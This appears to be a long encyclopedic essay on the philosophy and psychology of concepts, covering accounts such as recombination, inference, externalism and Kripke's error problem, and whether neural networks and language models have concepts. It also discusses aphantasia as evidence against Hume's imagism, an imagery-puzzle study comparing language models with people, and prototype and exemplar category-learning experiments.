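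Evans exempted from the constraint combinations that put things in the wrong category, such as the thought that a cup is a prime number, which few people can make sense of. The constraint may still be too strict for animals, which might recombine only some of their representations. Elisabeth Camp's weaker version requires only some systematic recombination. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes Camp's example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The best explanation may be that it represents the individual dogs separately from the roles it gives them. Camp also requires that representations be somewhat independent of the current stimulus, as when an animal takes a new route to food it cannot see.

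Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels offer another weaker condition, based on Irene Pepperberg's work with the parrot Alex. Unlike the parrot that only says "red", Alex could say whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even when the objects were new to him. Newen and Bartels hold that having one concept requires a *minimal semantic net*. To have the concept of red, a creature also needs a concept of a contrasting colour, such as green, and concepts of two contrasting properties of another sort, such as round and square. It must be able to combine red with round or square, but not with green. They accept that a creature has such a net if this is the most fruitful explanation of its behaviour.

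Some animals have concepts under these versions, but recombination is easy to build into a machine. A paint shop's stock list can combine every colour with every size of tin, but it has no concept of red. Recombination therefore cannot be enough for having a concept, even if every thinker needs some of it.

### Drawing conclusions

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), distinguished applying a concept from reliable sorting by what follows from the response. Brandom compared a parrot that says "That's red" with a person who makes the same report in the same circumstances. The person can conclude that the thing is coloured and not green. She can also infer that something is red because it is scarlet, and she knows that a coloured lamp is a reason to doubt her report. The parrot can't infer anything from the noise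 it makes. On this view, someone who applies a concept takes on a commitment that others can ask her to justify, and nobody could have only one concept, because each gets its content from its inferential relations to others.

This account covers concepts that an account based on recognition could not, such as those of "or", "not" and an electron. But it is hard to say which inferences matter. A painter draws many conclusions about red that a child does not. If all of them belong to the concept, the painter and the child do not share it, and anyone who learns something new about red acquires a different concept. If only some belong, the account needs a principled way to choose them. Brandom answers that people can communicate without accepting the same inferences, provided that each keeps track of what the others are committed to. He also denies that animals have concepts in this sense. Anyone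 impressed by Alex is likely to find that too strict, though some of what Alex did was close to inference.

### Connections with things and with other people

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that nothing inside a thinker, including her inferences, fixes what she is thinking about. He imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person there could have had the same images and made the same inferences as someone on Earth, yet each would have been thinking about the liquid on her own planet. Putnam also said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still use "elm" to talk about elms because he relied on other people who could tell them apart.

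In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. If he had meant something else by "arthritis", he would have had nothing to take back. He therefore had the concept despite seriously misunderstanding it. The example supports *externalism*, the view that a person's concepts depend partly on their surroundings or community.

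These connections may settle what a concept is about, but they do not show that someone has the concept, since temperature also affects the thermostat and the parrot also learned "red" from English speakers. The patient differs from the parrot because he uses "arthritis" in reasoning and gives up his claim when an expert corrects him, so the example depends on abilities that the other conditions describe. A direct connection with instances is not always necessary either, since people have concepts of unicorns and other things that never existed.

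### The problem of error

Any account of concepts as dispositions must explain how a person can have a concept and still misapply it. Suppose someone means dog by "dog" if and only if she is disposed to apply the word to all dogs and nothing else. At dusk, she is disposed to call some foxes dogs. The account then implies that, for her, "dog" applies to dogs and to foxes seen at dusk, and that she is right to call those foxes dogs. But she does mean dog, and she is wrong about the foxes. Saul Kripke pressed this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He argued that a description of how someone is disposed to use a word leaves out how she should use it, which depends on what she means by it.

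Kripke defined an operation, quaddition, that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all her past answers fit quaddition as well as addition. She may be disposed to say that 68 plus 57 is 125, but Kripke added that a person's dispositions are finite, and she has none about numbers too long for her to take in.

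One reply appeals to ideal conditions. Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog would not do so in daylight, close up and with time to look. This deals with many everyday mistakes, but the account must say which conditions are ideal without relying on what she means by "dog". That is difficult because the ideal conditions depend on what is being identified, and daylight helps with dogs but not with stars. A few foxes might also fool her even in daylight. The account could exclude those cases by defining ideal conditions as those in which she applies "dog" only to dogs, but it would then be circular.

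Kripke made the same charge about large numbers. Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, explain that we could imagine a person with unlimited memory in several ways, for example with a carbon-based or a silicon-based brain, and that these imaginary people might give different answers. Our only reason to prefer the one who adds is that we already think the real person means addition. Podlaskowski and Jones suggest leaving her memory limits out of the model instead, as a model of a planet's orbit leaves out its temperature. This avoids the choice, because there is only one way to leave memory out. It might help with long sums, but it helps less with someone who calls foxes dogs. To leave out whatever is irrelevant to her competence with "dog", a psychologist would have to decide whether that tendency is irrelevant, which is the question at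 issue. Podlaskowski and Jones are confident that science can identify irrelevant traits without assuming what people mean, but they do not claim to have answered Kripke completely.

Another reply returns to self-correction. According to *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski, 2012), Simon Blackburn held that what matters is the answer a person is disposed to "give and retain after investigation". Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog takes back the word "dog" when she walks up and sees its muzzle and tail. This is more promising than appealing to ideal conditions, because it relies on a disposition she actually has and on her own preference for the later answer. But she may never discover some mistakes, and investigation can mislead her, as when a confident friend persuades her that a chihuahua is not a dog. When a child stops calling horses dogs, it can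 also be unclear whether she has corrected a mistake or changed what she means by "dog". A speaker's willingness to defer to zoologists helps, but we would still need to explain what makes the zoologists right.

Blackburn thought his approach also covers long sums, since a person can repeat a procedure she already follows. Neil Tennant likewise appealed to a person's ability to check any single column of a sum. Podlaskowski objected that adding also requires taking the columns in order, and that nobody could do this for a trillion columns.

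The third reply appeals to biological function. As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) explains, a kind of brain activity may have helped ancestral frogs to reproduce because it carried information about flies. The same activity in a frog today has the function of carrying that information. If the frog snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake, whatever it is disposed to do. This allows for error without requiring the frog to notice it. But evolution leaves open how to describe the function. If nearly all the small dark moving things around ancestral frogs were flies, the activity's function might be to detect flies, or just to detect small dark moving things. In the second case, snapping at the pellet is not a mistake about what is there. Podlaskowski and Jones add that the dispositions evolution has selected are still finite.

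The same uncertainty arises for neural networks, because training selects internal states that help produce the right outputs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions that a network may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Snow is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. The function of the network's internal state might be to detect wolves, which it does badly, or to detect snow, which it does well. If wolves and snow always appeared together in training, the training history does not determine which function the state has.

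*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that a system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it for. The function of a part is whatever it does to contribute to that use, even if nobody knows about it. Roman builders did not know about the mineral structures that made their concrete durable in seawater, but the minerals still had the function of forming those structures. The paper's main argument is that researchers who study the inside of AI systems want to explain how the parts contribute to present uses, which may differ from what the system did in training.

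This account gives a clear sense in which the whole network is wrong when it labels a husky in the snow a wolf. It is less clear that any part of the network misrepresents a wolf. If a part helps with sorting only by responding to snow, its function seems to be to carry information about snow, and it does this correctly. Even simple devices also have functions. People can judge a thermostat with a stuck sensor to be in error because it fails to do what they use it for, but the child can also judge herself to be in error.

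### Concept proxies

Boge applies these ideas to neural networks and concludes that they probably develop *concept proxies*. A concept proxy is an internal state that does everything a concept would do in a certain range of tasks, but fails to do so in some task outside that range. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, though only because engineers built it in. He thinks neural networks are special because they develop proxies on their own.

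Boge's evidence includes a network that learned to generate realistic images while a second network tried to tell them from photographs. David Bau and colleagues found units in the first network whose activity correlated with trees in the image. When they set those units to zero, trees disappeared, so the units served part of the function that a concept of a tree serves for a person drawing a landscape. But other units added greyish-violet smudges to the network's pictures of bedrooms. A person would not learn to connect beds with such smudges, and Boge infers that the network had learned only which patterns of pixels go together.

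This is limited evidence against networks in general, because the generator only had to produce convincing images and never had to use information about beds for another purpose. Boge's definition also needs a criterion for which failures matter. A colour-blind person fails at some tasks involving red, but it would be odd to conclude that he has only a proxy for the concept.

Boge argues more generally that concepts are open to enrichment. A student may begin a course knowing only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics", and then connect it with more and more of what she learns. Boge doubts that a network can do this if its training only reduces a single measure of error. He presents this as a reason for caution, and allows that attributing concepts to systems will become easier to defend when they take in several kinds of input. But a single measure of error can reward success at many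 tasks, so the argument depends on what the training covers.

Raez (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, finds evidence that neural networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but warns that our ability to identify concepts in them is severely limited. Part of the difficulty resembles Kripke's problem, because researchers often specify a concept by collecting pictures of its instances, and any finite set of aeroplane pictures also fits many other concepts.

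### Language models

Language models produce new combinations of words and draw conclusions, so much of the debate about them concerns how their words connect to things in the world. Patrick Butlin argues that what a system can represent depends on what it is for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* lists him among those who derive an AI system's content from its history. On his account, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could represent the word "rash" but not rashes, because its only function was to continue text. When it correctly answered a question about an English king, it might have represented only that certain sentences are common. A medical chatbot's success depends on the patient's condition, so it would have reason to represent her rash, suspect shingles and ask questions to find out. Butlin says it could share our concept of a rash without seeing one, because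 it could rely on human speakers much as Burge's patient relies on his doctor.

Butlin does not count later uses of a system among its functions unless they shaped how it was made. But after a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers now usually train it further, for example by rewarding correct answers or programs that run. By Butlin's standard, this training could give chatbots functions that are not purely linguistic, so his conclusion about GPT-3 may not apply to them.

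*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) presents a more general obstacle. In its thought experiment, two communities in entirely different worlds share no concepts but use the same words with the same statistical patterns. Training on text from either community would produce the same model, so nothing in the model could determine which community's concepts its words express. The case resembles Putnam's distant planet, but an externalist would draw a different conclusion from it, because what is inside a person's head does not determine what her words are about either, and the model's text did come from one of the two worlds. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) uses externalism to describe how humans and AI systems could come to understand each other.

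*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) denies that this kind of connection is enough, arguing that language models learn patterns in what people say about the world but never reach the world itself. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill had proposed in 2022 that models capture important aspects of meaning through the roles concepts play in relation to one another. The 2025 paper replies that human concepts have their roles partly because of perception, action and shared standards, which a copy of the pattern lacks. However, people blind from birth can understand "red", so understanding a concept cannot always require perceiving its instances. A defender of the argument can answer that blind people perceive many other things and take part in a community that corrects them. The argument is also weaker against models that take images as well as text, although a camera alone connects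 a model to things only as a sensor connects a thermostat to the temperature.

Researchers also disagree about recombination. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) restates the challenge to explain *why* a network that can represent John loving Mary can also represent Mary loving John. A system that builds representations out of symbols has this ability by default, since both thoughts have the same parts. Paul Smolensky accepted that neural networks need a special design to achieve it and proposed a mathematical way to bind each item, such as John, to a role, such as the one who loves.

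*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) follows Robert Hadley in treating systematicity as a matter of degree. A weakly systematic system can handle new sentences only if each word appeared during training in every position the grammar allows. A strongly systematic system can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, including in clauses within longer sentences. Common words probably appear in most positions in a vast training text, so a model's success with ordinary sentences may show only weak systematicity.

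Nicholas Shea, replying to critics in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, says that we need not require free recombination for having concepts. He still sees a deep difference between people and current chatbots. He argues that human thinking combines general-purpose reasoning with more specialised ways of representing things, and that chatbots do not think in this hybrid way.

Two papers from 2025 are more favourable to language models. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* applies Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which holds that a system tacitly knows a rule if one underlying state explains all the steps that follow it. A system that stored each answer separately would fail this condition even if every answer was right. The paper argues that there is preliminary evidence that some language models meet Davies's conditions. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations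 from language prediction*, researchers used a few examples to prompt models to derive concepts from descriptions, and concluded that predicting language can by itself produce human-like conceptual representations. These arguments bear most directly on inference and internal organisation. They do less to show that a model could notice its own mistakes, and someone who thinks concepts need a connection with the world could accept both arguments and still doubt that the models have concepts.

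### Having a concept to some degree

The disagreement may partly come from treating concepts as something a system either has or lacks. Freiesleben points out that a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has learned addition to some extent. He concludes that neural networks probably learn some human concepts and some that humans do not use.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, propose a way to measure such differences. They compare word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*. The first has only a keyboard, so the user must supply nearly all of the text, which Rule and Piantadosi estimate at 587,000 bits of information. (A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.) The second has one unlabelled button for each of the book's 19 chapters. The buttons can be pressed in 19! (19 × 18 × ... ×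 1) different orders, so choosing the right one takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. The second program therefore possesses almost the whole text. A third program, with a single button for the whole book, needs even less information from the user.

Rule and Piantadosi define T(*c*) as the total information needed to specify a concept *c*, and R(*c*) as the information a learner must still get from outside to represent it. The smaller R(*c*) is relative to T(*c*), the more fully the learner possesses the concept. For the program with chapter buttons, R(*c*) is about one ten-thousandth of T(*c*). On this view, nobody possesses a concept absolutely or lacks it entirely.

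The proposal was developed to explain human learning and would be difficult to apply to a trained network. Calculating T(*c*) requires knowing what the concept consists of, and the other accounts differ on that. The measure also reflects how readily a system can produce something, not whether the system understands it. The program with a single button for *The Hobbit* produces the book readily without understanding any of it.

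Systems can differ in how many of their mistakes they correct, how widely they recombine, and how many of the relevant conclusions they draw. A system may do well on one condition and badly on another, so a single score could hide the difference between the paint shop's stock list and Alex. Each condition also suggests different things to look for in a trained system.

| Condition | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
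|---|---|---|
| Noticing and correcting errors | Without new labels or hints, the system takes back a wrong answer and whatever it had concluded from it, and does better on similar cases later. | When asked to check its answers, it changes right ones as readily as wrong ones. |
| Recombination | It handles combinations that researchers deliberately left out of training, including in the absence of a matching picture or description. | It succeeds only with combinations close to those in its training data. |
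| A place in inference | When it learns a new fact about a thing, it changes its answers to related questions consistently. | It defines a word correctly but contradicts itself about what follows from applying it. |
| A connection with things | Its answers depend on what kind of thing is present, even when researchers change the background, colour and other accompanying features. | Its answers follow a shortcut, such as snow, when the kind of thing stays the same. |
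| A connection with a community's usage | After a competent speaker corrects its use of a word, it applies the correction to new cases, and it resists corrections that it has good reason to think are wrong. | It repeats the correction but uses the word as before, or accepts any correction at all. |

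## Evidence from introspection and from people without mental imagery

Hume, unlike Price, held that people cannot think in general terms without mental images. This is a claim about what happens in people's minds, so evidence can count for or against it. For a long time the main evidence was introspection, people's observation of their own minds. Psychologists have since studied people who say they have no mental images.

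Introspection could not settle the dispute over abstract ideas because Locke's report differed from Berkeley's and Hume's, and nobody could check another person's report. Berkeley saw this difficulty and wrote that it would be pointless to argue with someone who claimed to have Locke's idea of a triangle. Karl Pearson noted in *Life of Francis Galton* that Berkeley surveyed only his own mind and admitted he did not know what other minds could do.

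In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James thought that philosophers had wrongly assumed that all human minds work like one typical mind, so each took his own imagination to be everybody's. James suggested that people differ in how sharply they can imagine things, and that this had helped prolong the dispute between Locke and Berkeley. He also accused Hume of letting theory override observation, writing that Hume could surely picture one of his own books without seeing every word on the page. The example is a good objection to Hume's argument that images must be as definite as the impressions they copy, but it does not show that anyone can picture a triangle without particular angles.

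### Galton's breakfast table

In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Francis Galton collected reports from many people instead of relying on one philosopher's. He asked them to think of their breakfast table as it was when they sat down to it that morning, and to describe how bright, sharp and colourful the picture was. He began with scientific friends because he expected them to answer accurately. To his astonishment, most of them said that mental imagery was unknown to them and that they had taken the "mind's eye" for a figure of speech. People he met in general society said they saw distinct, colourful images, and they kept to this when he pretended not to believe them.

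Galton ranked the answers of 100 men by vividness. At least half of them had distinguished themselves in science or other intellectual work. The first described his image as brilliant and distinct, and those in the middle called theirs fairly clear. The last wrote, "My powers are zero," and said that he recollected the table but did not see it. The man in 89th place had only a dim image of the absent scene but could still think about it accurately. He could list the herrings, the chickens and the pink flowers on the plates, and say where everyone had sat.

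The survey had weaknesses, and Galton acknowledged some of them. His correspondents were not a random sample, and he knew that some men without imagery had not bothered to reply. He also could not tell whether people who described their images differently had different experiences or only used words differently. He concluded from the answers that scientists as a class have feeble imagery, perhaps because sharp pictures get in the way of abstract thought. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins rejected the claim about scientists in *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* (2006). But even if most scientists have vivid images, a few accomplished thinkers without them would be enough to refute Hume's theory.

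### Composite portraits

Galton also tried to show how an image could be general. He exposed a single photographic plate to several faces in turn, each for a fraction of the time a full portrait needs. Features that all the faces shared came out clearly, those that a few shared were faint, and those found in only one face were invisible. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883), he proposed that memories blend in a similar way, and that many so-called abstract ideas should be called "cumulative ideas".

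With the photographs, Galton could answer the philosopher Sir William Hamilton, who had argued, much like Berkeley, that an image of man in general would have to be tall and short, fat and thin, all at once. According to Pearson, Galton conceded that a composite of men, women and children would be a blur, but he thought that portraits from a narrower group, such as adult men of one population, would combine into a good generic image. This works because the faces in such a group cluster around a typical face. Triangles do not cluster, so superimposing many would produce a smudge.

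Galton thought mental composites were worse than photographic ones, because people give too much weight to whatever is strange or striking. He also reported the objection that what people take for a generalisation is often just one memorable case.

Even a perfect composite image would not determine what the person was thinking about, and neither would the indeterminate images that Price allowed. James made this point with an example from the French writer Hippolyte Taine, who had seen twenty or thirty araucarias, a kind of spiky evergreen, in Kew Gardens. Taine had only a vague image of them, but he could recognise any araucaria without fail, and his idea applied to the whole class. James added that a blurred image is as much a single mental item as a sharp one. A person can have a dim image of an absent friend and mean only him, or a sharp image of one man and mean all mankind.

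### Thought without images at Würzburg

In the early 1900s, psychologists in Würzburg, under Oswald Külpe, tried to observe thinking as it happened. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* explains, two of his students, Mayer and Orth, had subjects respond to a spoken word with another word, then report everything that had passed through their minds in between. Mayer responded to "metre" with "trochee", the name of a metrical foot. Before answering, he noticed a peculiar conscious event that was neither an image nor an act of will, and that he could not describe further. Later the group asked people to interpret puzzling sentences and collected many more reports of conscious thoughts without images.

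Wilhelm Wundt, who had taught Külpe, objected to the method. The subjects gave their reports after finishing the task, so they were remembering, or perhaps reconstructing, their thoughts, and they were open to suggestion. They were also not neutral, since Mayer and Orth were two of the four subjects in their own experiment and Külpe often served as a subject.

Edward Titchener, another of Wundt's students, accepted the method but thought that the Würzburg subjects had used it badly. He held that people tend to report what an experience is *of* rather than what it is like. Someone looking at a rectangular table from an angle will say that she experiences a rectangle, but on Titchener's view the shape in her experience is a trapezium. He thought the Würzburg subjects had likewise reported the meaning of their thoughts and overlooked faint images or bodily sensations. His own trained observers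 found these, as his theory predicted. Contemporaries noticed that each laboratory's results matched its director's opinion, and the dispute damaged psychologists' confidence in introspection.

Price could accept some of the reports from both laboratories. If a concept is a disposition that can be partly active, a person about to say "trochee" might feel ready to say it without having an image. The readiness might also come with slight muscular tension. But this is an interpretation, and the reports are too unreliable to confirm it.

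### Aphantasia

The neurologist Adam Zeman introduced the word *aphantasia* in 2015 for the condition that some of Galton's correspondents had described. *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia* (Zeman, 2025) describes people whose conscious imagery while awake is markedly reduced or absent. The lifelong form, which is the relevant one here, affects the ability to form visual images at will.

Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ). People try to picture 16 things, such as a friend's face or a sunrise, and rate the vividness of each image from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. A person who scores 16 reports no image for any item. Estimates of the prevalence of aphantasia range from 1 to 4 per cent of the population.

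The questionnaire has the same weakness as Galton's survey, since it depends on what people say about their own experience. Suggate, Milton and Tree call this a significant problem for research on imagery. But there is now other evidence that the reports reflect a real difference. Zeman's review describes distinctive behavioural, physiological and neural signs of aphantasia. For example, most people's pupils narrow slightly when they imagine something bright, but Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no such response in a group of people with aphantasia.

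People with aphantasia can still think about things that are not in front of them. Preston Lennon, in *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?*, gives the example of saying how many windows are in one's kitchen. Most people probably picture the room and count, but some can answer without picturing anything. Experiments also suggest that people can do such tasks without imagery. Kay, Keogh and Pearson found in 2024 that people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate at mental rotation, a task in which people judge whether two shapes would match if one were turned. Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to draw scenes from memory, and those with aphantasia remembered less about the objects but remembered their locations no worse.

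These experiments test memory for scenes and shapes, and the evidence about kinds is less direct. Zeman links aphantasia, in some people, to poorer memory of their own past, poorer recognition of faces, and a tendency to work in science. These difficulties concern particular events and people. Hume's theory would predict difficulty thinking about dogs or triangles in general, and a person with that difficulty would be unlikely to do well in science.

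### The argument against Hume

Two philosophers at the University of Tartu, Tooming and Jakapi (2026), in *Aphantasia as a challenge for humean abstraction*, turn these facts into an argument against Hume:

1. If Hume is right, abstract thinking requires a person to use individual ideas in imagination, for instance by picturing one triangle while being ready to picture others.
2. Individual ideas, as Hume understood them, are mental images.
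3. People with severe aphantasia cannot use mental images in this way.
4. So if Hume is right, people with severe aphantasia cannot think abstractly.
5. But they can.

If all the premises are true, Hume is wrong. Some scholars would question the second premise. John Yolton denied that Hume's ideas are images, although Hume introduces them in the *Treatise* as "faint images" of sensory impressions. The fifth premise is hard to deny. Research in Estonia's *Aphantasia challenges a centuries-old theory of abstract thought* (2026) claims that people with aphantasia handle geometry and morality as well as anyone else, but the argument requires only that they can think about such things at all.

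Hume's defenders might treat aphantasia as an exception and say that everyone else uses images to think abstractly. Tooming and Jakapi reply that this would make the psychology of people with aphantasia radically different from everyone else's, which they find highly implausible. But in the Nautilus interview *What a Picture of a Dog Has to Do with Reason* (2026), Tooming suggests that people may achieve the same things in quite different ways. If so, some people's abstract thinking may well depend on images. The argument is therefore much stronger against Hume's claim that images are necessary than against the weaker claim that many people use them.

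#### Images without awareness

The most serious reply is to challenge the third premise on the grounds that people with aphantasia might have images without being conscious of them. If a mental image is an experience, this is a contradiction, but many psychologists use the term for a representation in the brain that normally produces such an experience. Whether that representation could occur without the experience is an open question.

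Some evidence favours the hypothesis that people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, report that a surprising number of them show priming from imagery, meaning that trying to imagine something affects how they respond to what they see next. Researchers have also decoded information related to imagery from activity in the visual cortex of people with aphantasia. Tooming, however, describes a 2025 experiment in which people with severe aphantasia showed no priming effects, conscious or unconscious. He thinks the experiment was well conducted but notes that nobody has replicated it. Scholz (2025), in *Mental imagery through the lens of aphantasia*, reviews evidence on both sides and concludes that people with aphantasia do not have unconscious imagery.

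The activity in the visual cortex is also hard to interpret. Tooming says recent studies suggest that it represents things in a different format from ordinary imagery. The Brains Blog's *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* (2025) asks whether a representation that lacks the format of perception should count as imagery at all. If imagery need not have that format, an imagist could call any useful brain activity an image, and no experiment could count against the theory. The evidence so far leaves unconscious imagery possible, but such imagery would not help anyone who relied on introspection to show that thinking involves images.

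#### Other senses, space and movement

A person who cannot picture a dog might imagine its bark or the feel of its coat. This could explain how some people with aphantasia think about dogs, but others have no imagery in any of the senses, and Tooming and Jakapi argue that these people also think abstractly.

Ian Phillips, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, proposes that many people with aphantasia lack images of how objects look but keep a sense of how things are arranged in space. This would explain why they do well at mental rotation and remember where things were in a scene. Tooming and Jakapi reply that such a sense lacks the sensory detail that Hume required of ideas. They are right about Hume, but a modern imagist might drop that requirement. A sense of a triangle's layout still includes particular angles, so it could do what Hume thought an image did, though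 it would help less with thinking about colours or justice.

Simulated movement raises a similar possibility. Tooming mentions evidence that some people solve rotation tasks by simulating how they would handle the objects. He calls this imagistic in a way but not visual. He therefore regards Barsalou, whose simulations include movement, as only partly a target of the argument. The philosopher Jesse Prinz is a clearer target because, on Tooming's account, he holds that concepts absolutely need images.

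#### Keeping the readiness and dropping the image

Suppose a woman with aphantasia hears that the three angles of every triangle are equal. She pictures nothing, but she thinks of the words "right-angled triangle" and sees that the claim is false. Hume's mechanism for finding counterexamples has worked without an image. Tooming and Jakapi reject this as a defence of Hume, because he thought that people need images to understand the words. They are right about his theory as a whole, but he explains generality mainly by our readiness to think of other cases. If words can also prompt us to think of those cases, we can keep his explanation and reject imagism, which is close to Price's view.

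Aphantasia does not show that Price was right, however. Tooming thinks Locke may have held that people need perception to acquire their first ideas, but can then form abstract thoughts without images. People with aphantasia perceive the world normally, so aphantasia is consistent with that view. It is also consistent with the *language of thought* hypothesis, according to which people think in an inner code with its own words and structure. Both views treat a concept as something in the mind and not just as an ability. Evidence from aphantasia can show whether general thought requires conscious images, but not what a concept is.

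### Imagery tasks for language models

If people can do without mental images, a system trained mainly on text might too. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) tested this with a task that Finke, Pinker and Farah devised in 1989 to study mental imagery. In one example, a person imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The word "umbrella" isn't in the instructions, and psychologists had thought that people could find the answer only by inspecting a mental image.

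McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original puzzles and wrote 48 new ones, with up to four steps each. They gave 100 people 15 puzzles each. The participants listened to recorded instructions and had to solve the puzzles without drawing. A range of language models received the instructions in writing. A puzzle could have several reasonable answers, so 376 other people rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended shape, from 1 to 5. These raters gave high marks to answers that merely named the letters, such as "bd", despite instructions not to. McCarty and Morales therefore also rated every answer themselves and averaged the two ratings. This dealt with the problem, but it meant that half of each score came from people who knew the intended answers.

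| Participant | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The best models of 2025 thus did better than the average person. The lead of o3 is less secure than McCarty and Morales suggest, because its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to correct for multiple comparisons. GPT-5 scored only 2.04 when they limited its reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, to a minimum. When they had o3 generate a picture at each step, its score fell to 2.77. Good pictures might still help, since image generators often make mistakes when they combine parts, and the pictures o3 generated may have been poor.

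The models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. McCarty and Morales wrote most of the puzzles for the experiment, including one in which an S, a C, a line and a D form a computer mouse, and no model solved all 12 of the older puzzles.

It is less clear that language alone was enough. The companies behind the most successful models do not publish their designs, and a model trained on pictures as well as text may have learned about shapes from the pictures. Qwen 3 VL, which takes images, did not do significantly better than Qwen 3, which takes only text, but both did so badly that the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models. McCarty and Morales also consider whether the models represent spatial relations in a form that is neither a sentence nor a picture, much as Phillips proposes for people with aphantasia.

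The results do not show how people solve the puzzles either, since two systems can reach the same answer by different means. But they weaken the test, because a high score is no longer good evidence that someone used a mental picture. The human scores weaken it further, since McCarty and Morales found no significant correlation between people's VVIQ scores and their success (*r* = −0.17, *p* = 0.09). The only participant with the minimum VVIQ score came fifth out of 100, while four of the seven with the most vivid imagery finished 77th or lower. One person with aphantasia proves little, but if the task depended on conscious images, those who reported the most vivid ones should have had an advantage.

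McCarty and Morales call the models' ability "emergent" imagery that may not be pictorial. If a mental image is an experience, the models' scores are not evidence that they have mental images. This matters less for a dispositional account. A model that uses a few instructions about letters to work out that a shape would look like an umbrella has done some of what Price meant by thinking in absence, whatever form its internal representations take. But this does not show that it could pick out an umbrella in a photograph, or that it would advise someone to take one when it rains.

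## Category-learning experiments with people and pigeons

Locke's general idea and Hume's readiness to recall particular dogs could each explain how a person recognises a new dog, and people could not tell by introspection which explanation was right. From the 1960s, psychologists tried to find out by using artificial categories, so that they knew every instance a learner had encountered.

### A pattern nobody had seen

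Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the best-known of these experiments in 1968, in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*. They started with random arrangements of nine dots and made distorted copies of each by moving the dots according to a statistical rule. Each original arrangement was the *prototype*, or central pattern, of its category. Participants saw only distorted copies and learned which ones belonged together. They then sorted further patterns, including the prototypes. As Collier reports, they sorted the prototypes as efficiently as the patterns they had practised on. They also found the prototypes easier to sort than other new patterns from the same categories.

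Posner and Keele concluded that people extract information about the prototype from the instances. *Prototype theories* developed this idea. They propose that a learner stores the average of a category and sorts new things by how closely they resemble it. This average is more like one of Galton's composite portraits than Locke's abstract idea, because it leaves nothing out, and every dot in it has a definite position.

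Later experiments seemed to support a stored average. Immediately after training, people are usually most accurate at sorting the patterns they practised on. Weeks later, their accuracy on those patterns has often fallen to or below their accuracy on the prototypes, which has changed much less. If people store the average separately from the instances, they may forget it more slowly. Posner and Keele also found that people who had learned more varied copies were better at sorting highly distorted new ones, perhaps because variety had helped them find what the copies shared.

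But Posner and Keele wrote in their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reprints, that the abstraction might happen during learning or only when people first saw the prototype. In the second case, people might have stored only instances during learning.

### Sorting by remembered instances

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer developed that possibility in 1978. An *exemplar* is a stored memory of one instance. On their theory, a learner compares a new item with all the exemplars of each category and tends to choose the category whose exemplars are, in total, more similar to it. A prototype has more close neighbours among the training patterns than any other pattern. People should therefore find it easy to sort, even if they have never seen it or worked out an average.

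Medin and Schaffer calculated similarity by multiplying. If two items match on one feature and have similarities of 0.3 and 0.5 on two others, their overall similarity is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A few close neighbours therefore count for more than many distant ones. To test the theory, they taught people categories of items with four features, each of which had two possible values. Writing the values as 1 and 0, the categories were:

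| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

The prototype of A is 1111, because 1 is the more common value of every feature. A prototype theory predicts that people will find 1110 easier than 1010, because 1110 differs from the prototype in one feature and 1010 in two. But 1110 also has two close neighbours in category B, 1100 and 0110, while 1010 has two close neighbours in A and none in B. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, and the chance of choosing A is A's share of the total similarity. The exemplar theory then predicts that people will put 1110 in A about 76 per cent of the time and 1010 about 92 per cent. People did find 1010 easier to learn.

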